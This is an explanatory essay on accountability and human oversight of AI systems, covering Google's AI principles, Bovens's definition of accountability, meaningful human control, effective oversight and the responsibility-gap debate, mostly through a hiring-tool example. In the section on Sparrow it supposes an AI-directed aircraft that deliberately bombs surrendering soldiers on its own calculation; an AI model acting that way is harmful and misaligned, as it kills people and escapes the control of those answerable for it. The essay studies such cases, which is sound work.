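# Accountability and human control of AI systems: what oversight, feedback and appeal mean in practice

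## The promise of feedback, appeal and human control, and the terms it uses

Accountability and human control of AI systems are the arrangements by which people direct what these systems do, step in when they go wrong, and answer for the harm that results. They matter wherever an organisation uses software to rank, recommend or decide, such as when it determines who gets a job interview, a loan, a benefit payment or insurance cover for a medical treatment. They also matter for militaries with weapons that select targets, and for companies that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and choose their own intermediate actions. "Human oversight" is the usual name for the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Companies have publicly promised it and legislators have required it, often alongside some right to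 complain or appeal. It is much harder to find out whether such a promise works than whether someone made it, partly because its terms are vague.

### Google's principle of 2018

In June 2018 Google announced seven principles for its work on AI and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and product development. The company was then facing protests from its staff over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense to develop AI for analysing drone footage. The fourth principle in Google's *AI Principles*, "Be accountable to people", is two sentences long. In it, the company promised to design systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and to keep its AI technologies under "appropriate human direction and control".

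These are four different promises, and an example from hiring shows how much they differ. An employer buys a tool that scores job applicants out of 100. The company that built the tool is the developer ("provider" in the EU AI Act), and the employer, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. A recruiter, the reviewer, looks over the scores before any applicant hears back. She can put a low scorer through or turn a high scorer down, and a decision that departs from the tool's output is called an override. One applicant, the affected person, scores 41 and gets a rejection email. He wants to know why, and he wants somebody to look at his application again.

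Feedback would let him tell the employer or the developer that the tool misread his CV. They might use the information to improve the next version, but his rejection would stand and nobody would owe him a reply. An explanation would give him the reasons for the 41. In its early 2019 white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, Google observed that a lay user may want an explanation as grounds to contest a decision, whereas staff at a certification authority need a fuller technical account of how the system works in general. Knowing the reasons would not change the outcome, though. For that he needs an appeal, a request for someone with the power to alter the decision to look at it again.

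Unlike feedback and appeal, control is not promised to him. The people who exercise it work for the employer or the developer, and they may have a lot of control even if he has no way to reach them. A developer also cannot keep a promise of appeal by itself. It can build a button marked "request a review", but only the employer can assign someone to review the requests.

### Who decides what is appropriate

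The word "appropriate" appears in both sentences of the principle. Within days, McGregor and Ng (2018) objected in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* that Google had promised appropriate control "without explaining who decides what is appropriate and on what basis". They also found nothing on how Google would remedy harm to people's rights or how those affected could bring a claim. They wanted the principles to include human rights impact assessments and independent review.

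Google gave a partial answer that December, when it described its internal review of new projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation" team handled daily operations and first assessments, a group of senior experts from across the parent company, Alphabet, provided expertise, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. The company reported more than 100 reviews so far. At least a few had consequences. For example, Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service while it worked through the technology and policy questions. Google therefore decided what was appropriate, but the basis for its decisions remained open because it described its principles as "intentionally high-level" to allow for changing circumstances. It said it would add an external advisory group, but none of the existing bodies gave people outside the company a way to take part.

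Google's 2019 white paper discusses the difficulty more openly than the principle does. In it, Google asked governments to determine which decisions need a meaningful human role, and suggested that legal judgments of criminality and certain life-altering medical decisions always do. It also warned that a human check is often not a fail-safe. Google argued that people can seldom check every recommendation, so they tend to see only the cases where the system has low confidence, and its high-confidence mistakes go through. In the hiring case, a recruiter who reads only the borderline applications will not see the application of someone the tool wrongly scored at 12 with high confidence.

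### The wording since February 2025

Google replaced the seven principles on 4 February 2025. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, said that billions of people now use AI, that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published their own frameworks, and that countries were competing for leadership in the technology. The new text has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the second heading, *Our AI Principles* commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to match user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

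| Promise | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | "opportunities for feedback" | "feedback mechanisms" |
| Explanation | "relevant explanations" | not mentioned |
| Appeal | opportunities for "appeal" | not mentioned |
| Control | "human direction and control" | "human oversight" |

Google also removed the heading "Be accountable to people". The removal is weak evidence about Google's practice, because a company can drop a word and keep the procedure. Richardson and King (2026), both Google executives, write in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that the company applies its AI Principles to its products and research. But outsiders have lost a public commitment that they could hold the company to. An applicant rejected by a Google-built tool could once have pointed to a published promise of an explanation and an appeal. The change from "direction and control" to "oversight"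 arguably weakens the commitment too, since a person can oversee a process that somebody else directs.

Critics at the time mostly focused on other issues. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) criticized Google for dropping its pledge not to build technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights, and called the reference that replaced it "almost meaningless". The rewrite kept the word "appropriate", so McGregor and Ng's question applies equally to the new sentence.

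### What it takes to be accountable

Organisations often use the word "accountable" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens tried to define accountability narrowly enough that it could be checked. He was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also fits companies fairly well. On his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify to that forum what it did, the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and it may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

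Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only providing information, not being held to account. The forum doesn't have to impose any. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but still get people redress. Bad publicity can count as a consequence, and so can a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision.

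Several practices that pass for accountability do not meet this test. When an organisation publishes information, no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Consultation informs decisions not yet made, whereas an account concerns past conduct. Bovens treats control as a broader category than accountability, since a superior can direct people through orders or money without anyone having to justify anything.

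Of Google's four promises, appeal comes closest to accountability, provided that the person who hears it can question the recruiter and change the result, because the power to amend a decision is one of Bovens's consequences. Feedback is a form of consultation. An explanation provides the reason-giving part of accountability, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls answerability, but an organisation can be answerable in this sense without risking anything. Human direction and control may happen entirely inside the company. The principle named no forum and no consequence. Google's internal reviews made product teams explain themselves to executives, which is a kind of accountability, but not to the "people" in the heading. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality for which one praises an organisation, from accountability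 as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call it to account. Google's heading refers to the virtue, although an outsider can test only for the mechanism.

Even a well-equipped forum may struggle to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. In the hiring case, the developer chose the training data, the employer's managers chose the pass mark, and the recruiter approved the list. A court can avoid the problem by holding the employer liable as an organisation. It can also call the person at the top to answer for everyone, or try to judge each individual by what he or she did. Bovens considers this last option the most morally adequate, and it demands the most evidence.

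### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control rely heavily on the term "loop", which means a decision-making process that a machine carries out wholly or partly. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, contains definitions that others still cite. A robotic weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction.

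The scheme is fairly easy to apply to hiring. A recruiter is in the loop if no rejection is sent until she confirms it. She is on the loop if rejection emails go out overnight unless she stops them. If the tool rejects everyone who scores below 50 and nobody checks the results, there is no human in the loop for those applicants, even if the recruiter reviews the rest carefully.

However, people do not use these terms consistently. Google's white paper applies "human in the loop" to any otherwise automated system that includes people at one or more points in the decision-making process, which would also cover the overnight emails. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Department of Defense should stop assessing AI in these terms. He points out that a person's position depends on how one draws the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a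 car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver, who steers and switches the system on, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance.

DiNapoli's other objections are more serious. The vocabulary sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement, so a recruiter who clicks "confirm" every four seconds is as much in the loop as one who reads each CV. It also draws attention away from earlier choices in design and testing, and encourages policymakers to think that adding a person at the end is enough. Human Rights Watch recognized part of this problem in 2012, when it classed weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to count. DiNapoli prefers to ask whether humans have meaningful control, a standard for which philosophers have proposed tests. There is less reason to abandon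 the terms in hiring. They describe a person's place in a process, and they do no harm as long as nobody treats them as a measure of what that person achieves there.

### Control over an output, the settings and the deployment

What someone has power over is a better guide to what they can achieve. Google's white paper contains a rough scale of the control an operator can have over an AI system. At the lowest level, the operator has no control. At the second, the operator can choose whether to engage the system, at the third, reject its output, and at the highest, set custom limits on what it does. In Google's example of such a limit, a shop never lets its system refuse a small refund to a loyal customer in good standing. Each level includes the powers below it, and the scale describes a single operator. In a working organisation, these powers often belong to different people, all of whom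 are overseers in the sense that they have some oversight duty.

The recruiter controls one output at a time. A personnel manager and, in part, the developer control the settings (the pass mark, the weight given to experience, and the kinds of job the tool is used for). The executive who signed the contract, and could end it, controls deployment.

Suppose 400 people apply, 60 of them have a gap of more than a year in their employment, and the tool takes 15 points off for it. The recruiter notices a few odd scores and overrides five. She has exercised real control, but the other 55 people still carry the penalty. She may not know there is a pattern, since she sees files one by one. The manager could remove the penalty for everybody in an afternoon if someone told him about it. The executive could withdraw the tool, which would protect future applicants but wouldn't help the man with 41 points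 unless somebody also reopened his file. His appeal therefore has to reach someone who can change his score, and a complaint about the pattern has to reach someone who can change the settings or withdraw the tool. A promise of "human control" that doesn't specify whether it covers single outputs, settings or deployment can be true of one and not the others.

The formal power to reject a system's outputs or stop using it can also be hard to exercise in practice. In Google's scale, the ability to reject outputs goes together with a detailed understanding of the system, expert training and tools for spotting problems. Many recruiters will be able to reject outputs but have none of these. The white paper notes that switching off a system on which an organisation depends can harm others or have legal consequences, and it recommends planning a fallback and an approval process beforehand. An employer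 that has cut its recruitment staff from ten to two, for example, may have the right to cancel the contract but too few staff to manage without the system.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this works, and they are not interchangeable. Philosophical analysis can establish what control a recruiter would need for it to be fair to blame her, but not how often recruiters have it. Statutes and guidance show what the employer must do, but not whether employers do it. Controlled experiments can measure how the tool's score affects reviewers' judgement by giving them the same applications with and without it, though the participants usually have no backlog and no manager waiting. Records from deployed systems come from real work, but they are hard to interpret. If a recruiter overrides one score in a hundred, the tool may be very good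 or she may have stopped checking the applications. Case reports can trace a single failure from the contract to the person harmed. They prove that such a failure can happen but give little indication of how common it is, because most never reach a court or a newspaper.

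## What makes human control meaningful: the philosophical accounts

"Meaningful human control", the standard DiNapoli favors over talk of loops, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the phrase became popular before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave a detailed account, which later philosophers have applied, refined and criticized.

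They start from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process has to respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to act differently would have led her to do so. A man whose severe agoraphobia stops him from leaving the house to help someone in trouble outside fails this condition, even though he knows he ought to help. Second, the process has to be her own, which means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them. Someone who chooses to settle an important matter by tossing a coin can still be blamed for the decision.

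Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to cover tools as well as minds. If an employer makes a decision partly through software, the software is part of the decision process, and the conditions apply to the people and the software together. They call the adapted conditions tracking and tracing, and hold that a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

### Tracking: does the system respond to the right reasons?

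To satisfy the tracking condition, a decision-making system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effect. It must detect the facts that matter and behave as people's reasons require given those facts.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer believes he is watching this year's Wimbledon final, sees Federer win, and switches off. The broadcaster was showing last year's match during a rain break, and Federer later wins this year's too. The viewer's belief that Federer won this year is true, but he does not know it, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Whether a system tracks something depends on what it would do if things were different, so a good record alone cannot establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give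 the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The hiring tool that takes 15 points off for a gap in employment could have the same defect. Suppose the managers wanted the penalty because the job involves software that changes quickly, and they worry that people who have been away will be out of date. One applicant spent her gap on a full-time course in that software. The managers' reason counts in her favour, but she still loses 15 points because the tool responds to the gap rather than to how current her skills are. The developer could test for this by submitting pairs of CVs that differ in only one respect. The score should change with the date of the last relevant training, but not when a gap is added and the skills are equally recent.

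The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They may belong to designers, managers or legislators, so a tool can be under control while it frustrates the recruiter who uses it. Control also does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander culpable. Similarly, if an employer wants to keep out people who took time off to raise children and its tool does so reliably, the tool is under control, though the employer's aim is wrong.

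### Tracing: does anyone both understand the system and own its effects?

A drunk driver who cannot control his car at the moment of a crash is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to cases involving several people and a machine. For example, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision avoidance system should find out beforehand whether it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He cannot inspect everything himself, so responsibility for an accident may trace back past him to engineers or inspectors. The designers also have a duty not to make his checks unduly difficult.

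The formal condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against her.

An organisation can easily have both kinds of understanding and still fail, because different people hold them. The developer's engineers may know that the tool handles career gaps badly but assume that any employer will check for it. The employer's personnel manager may fully accept that she answers for hiring but believe, from the sales material, that the tool measures skills. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, in which no human seems fairly responsible for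 a harm.

Requiring a person to approve a system's recommendations does not ensure that this person is responsible for the outcome. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a case from earlier work by Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, an HR executive with the final say on hiring, rejects an applicant called April because a system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He cannot see how it arrives at its recommendations. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not to blame, because he lacked the necessary knowledge of what he was doing. If they are right, the tracing condition has to be met by someone else, perhaps at the developer, who knew or could have found out about the bias and who accepts a share of responsibility for what the system does.

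The condition can also be read loosely, since someone "in the position to understand" a tool may never have opened its test report. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs, and they want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm. The looser reading may be enough to justify blame afterwards, but prevention requires the stricter one, because a manager who could have read the report but did not cannot act on what it says.

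### Control without a reviewer on every case

A different version of the hiring tool would pass. In this version, the managers write down what they are looking for, including current skills, and the application form asks people what they did during any gap. The developer runs the paired-CV tests before the tool goes into use and after every update. The tool sends applications it cannot score reliably to a recruiter. The personnel manager has studied the test results and allows the tool only for the jobs on which the developer tested it. She knows its remaining weaknesses and that rejected applicants may hold her responsible. Some rejections still go out overnight without anyone reading the file.

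In the version without meaningful human control, a recruiter confirms all 400 decisions herself, but she does not know that the tool still penalises employment gaps regardless of skills. The manager trusts the tool's brochure.

This result follows from the account's view that a person can guide an outcome through technology from far away and long beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who say that control always requires a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Control depends instead on whether the system responds to the person's reasons. She can also make the system's task easier by changing its surroundings. In their example, a city could keep control of self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists by giving the cars separate lanes. The question about gaps on the application form works in much the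 same way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think that following an official procedure is enough. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it is deployed, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether an enemy could tamper with the software. They doubt one can assume that commanders will manage this just because the rules require it. A personnel manager has less to judge, but she too can sign a form without understanding the tool. This kind of control shifts work from the reviewer to whoever sets the terms of use, who then needs the time and training to do it. Neither condition gives the rejected applicant an appeal, so a tool that meets both could still turn down the wrong person and leave her no way to contest the decision.

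### What a single overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and software, so they are of limited help to an employer who wants to know whether a particular recruiter can do her job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address this narrower question in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

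Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A recruiter has a pseudo-option if she can mark a low-scoring applicant "reconsider" but nobody acts on the mark. An unattractive option still counts as real. If she can prevent a rejection by filling in a long form, she has causal power, even if she rarely uses it.

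Epistemic access means that the person overseeing a system knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what she could do about it and what would happen if she did. The recruiter lacks it if she sees a score of 41 but not that the system deducted 15 points for the employment gap. She needs only enough knowledge for the purpose, not perfect knowledge. She may need social as well as technical knowledge, for example that women more often have gaps because they cared for children.

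Self-control is the overseer's ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused on it. Reading the three-hundredth CV of the day is probably similar when the tool has been right about nearly all the others.

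The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the overseer want to reduce the risks, with due regard to other interests. A racist who overrides high scores for applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Role conflict is a more ordinary cause of failure. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the scores. If she can correct it only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study in which researchers worked out interface ideas in workshops, suggests that satisfying and motivating work makes good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests. For example, if a recruiter's bonus depends on speed, a better interface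 would do little to change her incentive to rush.

Employers can also weaken these conditions by accident when they make reviewers more accountable. Sterz and colleagues point out that if a recruiter has to file a report whenever she overrides a score but never when she accepts one, she may let a bad score stand because she fears she could not justify the change.

The first three conditions also make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues can equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an employer gives a recruiter no real power to change outcomes, she cannot protect applicants, and it would be unfair to blame her for failing to. But a recruiter who comes to work drunk lacks self-control while she reads the files, so by the definition she is not responsible for what she misses. Explaining why she is still at fault requires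 the idea of tracing, which locates the fault in her earlier decision to drink.

*Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link between choice and responsibility. In its experiment on human oversight, which involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash. These are participants' perceptions, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own power. Still, appointing people as overseers may not be enough to make them feel responsible.

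The four conditions make an imprecise test because two of them, causal power and epistemic access, are defined using the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot requires different powers from overseeing an admissions tool, and they do not try to say how much is enough in a given setting. The conditions are better for explaining why one recruiter's oversight is bound to fail than for showing that another's will succeed, which somebody would have to measure.

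### Oversight as organised work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure of effectiveness in its definition of human oversight. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. It defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk, and says people should intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Effectiveness depends on how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A well-trained, well-meaning recruiter whose overrides leave applicants no better off might satisfy Sterz and colleagues' account on paper, but her oversight would not count as effective under this definition.

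"Deliberate" means an organisation has to assign the work and train people for it, and may have to spread it over several layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring example in which applicants record video interviews, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their ratings.

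| Layer | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors in one interview | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Performance and fairness measures across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the rating model |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Warn the others, stop the model or propose a fix |

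The layers solve a problem that the recruiter with 60 penalised applicants could not, because the technician sees the whole group and can stop the model. But they also bring back the danger that tracing identifies, since the technician may understand the fault while only the compliance officer feels responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues rely on reports between the layers to bring understanding and responsibility together. When they filled in their own template for the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This was a paper exercise, so it shows that the template can expose such a weakness, but not that the arrangement would protect applicants. The arrangement also gives rejected applicants no way to raise a problem themselves, so someone whose microphone failed depends on the hiring manager noticing the warning.

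The framework separates three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the transcription breaks down, the hiring manager watches the video herself.
- **Error detection:** a human notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. The manager sees a rating of 30, checks the transcript and finds that the software misheard half the answers.
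- **Synergy:** the human corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

An employer that promises "human oversight" could mean handover, error detection or synergy. For handover, the manager must be able to tell that something has broken. For error detection, she needs a visible sign that a plausible-looking rating is wrong. For synergy, she must avoid adding mistakes of her own. Synergy is particularly hard to verify in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

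### When reasons do not settle the matter

Tracking assumes that human reasons favour one output over another. Kozlovski argues that sometimes they do not, even when properly weighed, and calls this reasons underdetermination. For example, one applicant for a sales job may have ten years' experience, while another has four but speaks three languages that customers use. The managers may consider everything and find neither better. The two need not be exactly equal, since another six months' experience for the first might still not settle the choice. The AI tool scoring them nevertheless gives one 74 and the other 71. That ranking comes from the tool's weights or training data and does not match any judgement the managers hold.

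Kozlovski sees this as a problem for both conditions. It is unclear what it would mean for the tool to respond correctly, and a manager who has to justify the result may have no reason to offer for choosing one applicant over the other. A defender of the account could reply that the tool should report such pairs as too close to rank and leave the choice to a person, or that the managers could adopt a tie-break in advance and take responsibility for it, like the person who decides by tossing a coin. Either reply seems workable if someone can tell which cases are undetermined, but a single score out of 100 hides this. The objection does not apply to clearer failures, such as the applicant who spent her gap on the right course. The managers' reasons favoured her, and the tool still marked her down.

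Kozlovski notes that the reasons a system must track could be those that actually motivate people or those they ought to act on. The biased employer's tool passes on the first reading and may well fail on the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which norms apply. Tracking is therefore unsuitable as a purely technical test, since an auditor could run the paired CVs but someone else would have to decide what should change the score.

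### When a demand for control amounts to a ban

Some accounts of meaningful human control demand more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do, requiring a person to supervise the system while it runs. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that this requirement is a "ban in disguise" for a system designed to run without supervision. He writes about weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, and he assumes that their users are trying to obey the law. In his view, users can still exercise control by limiting beforehand how and against what the weapon operates, and by tying each deployment to a specific human decision.

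In hiring, a rule that a recruiter must decide every case is likewise a ban on automatic rejection. Its supporters could reasonably answer that they want a ban. Wood's objection works against people who present the rule as a condition for using automated hiring tools, but not against those who openly argue for a ban. Hiring also allows a remedy that weapons do not, because an employer can later reopen a rejected application.

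Wood also doubts that control depends on tracking moral reasons. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at a temperature that feels right to him. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and could fall ill in a cold room. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office. He has a moral reason to keep the office warm, but the thermostat cannot register that reason. Wood maintains that the thermostat is still under his control and that he has simply forgotten his duty to his colleague.

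Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partially answer this by holding that context determines which reasons a system has to track. One might not expect a thermostat to track a visitor's health. It is harder to dismiss the case of a hiring tool that deducts points for a year of cancer treatment because no manager thought about illness when setting the penalty. On the tracking account, the employer lacked meaningful control over the tool in this respect. On Wood's view, the employer had control and used it carelessly, which makes it harder for the employer to blame the software.

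## Who is answerable when an AI system causes harm: the responsibility debate

If an employer blames its software for rejecting an applicant, the applicant has nobody to hold to account, because a program cannot pay damages or regret what it did. Blaming the software is a weak excuse when the employer was careless, but some harms seem to happen even when everyone took care. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will cause more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold any human responsible.

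### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and users of some learning machines can neither predict nor control particular things that those machines do.
3. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
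4. Therefore harms will occur for which nobody is responsible, and their number will grow.

Matthias thinks the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is answerable for the fire, but the maker is answerable if the candle explodes.

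No manual can list what a machine will do after months of adapting to its surroundings. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error to shorten waiting times. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but the system has to make mistakes to get there. Knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance would not help either, since that does not guarantee that any particular lift will avoid errors.

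The second premise is weaker for a system that stops learning before anyone buys it. Matthias points out that people can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it, but testing can reveal quite a lot. If the developer of the hiring tool had tested it with paired CVs, it would have discovered the penalty for employment gaps. Not knowing about the fault is hardly an excuse for a developer that skipped the test. The premise supports the conclusion only if it is limited to what people could not reasonably have found out.

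Matthias briefly considers having a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Employers who use software to screen CVs do have recruiters who could check its output. But a recruiter who read every CV as carefully as before would save no time, so the employer has a reason to want a lighter check.

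### Sparrow's version for weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

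Sparrow rules out the programmers unless they were negligent, because a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. He accepts that commanding officers are responsible for the autonomous weapons of his day, just as armies already hold them responsible when artillery shells land off target, but he thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. He also rules out the machine, since punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

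Matthias wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because he holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death. His argument extends to lifts or hiring only with a similar premise about them, and few people would insist that someone must be answerable for every long wait for a lift.

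Sparrow's argument also depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, in which a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and values. A tool that scores CVs does not do this. It may be unpredictable, but Sparrow accepts that unpredictability alone leaves the person who deployed the system responsible, as with artillery.

Sparrow expects that having a human approve each attack will avoid the problem only for a while, because faster combat will push armies to drop the requirement. Even while it lasts, approval may not settle who is responsible. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot made the final decision but relied on the system for the most important fact. A recruiter who sees only a score of 41 is in much the same position.

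### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Someone who cannot foresee a particular harm may still know that harms of that kind are likely. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians, as can a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. This is tracing again, applied to the decision to deploy. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke spreads responsibility along the military chain of command rather than assigning it to one person.

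Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point" from responsibility for the particular delay. He is right, but for someone who wants to prevent harm, it is usually more useful to examine the decision to sell or deploy, because somebody could have made that decision differently.

The reply does not cover every case. Suppose a personnel manager studies a hiring tool's test results, limits the tool to suitable jobs and arranges spot checks. The tool still rejects a good applicant because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The manager controlled the deployment, but it is hard to say what she did wrong.

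Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can accept some harms for which no one is to blame. People accept that bridges occasionally collapse, provided the builders took all reasonable precautions. For AI, Simpson and Müller would require the tolerated rate of failure to be as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable. But they object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges, and that experts who set the standard alone would be judging themselves. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying solely on the opinion of other doctors.

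Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, drop the requirement that a person must control a machine to be responsible for it. They propose that a person could accept a prestigious office on the condition that she answers for whatever the machine does. This makes it clear in advance who will answer, and a senior officer might freely agree to it. The proposal is less convincing for a recruiter whose contract makes her answerable for an AI hiring tool. She gets no prestige in return, did not choose the tool and may not be able to afford to refuse.

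### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides replies to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much concern and those that treat it as a problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap and describes responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Kiener (2025) thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsible people, since many agents may each be responsible for the same harm.

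Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that a gap can be welcome when every option seriously wrongs someone. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equal claims to it, a doctor may feel guilty whichever patient she picks, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that burden. This is a reasonable case for tolerating a gap in such choices, but it does not excuse the hiring tool's blanket penalty for employment gaps, where a better decision was available.

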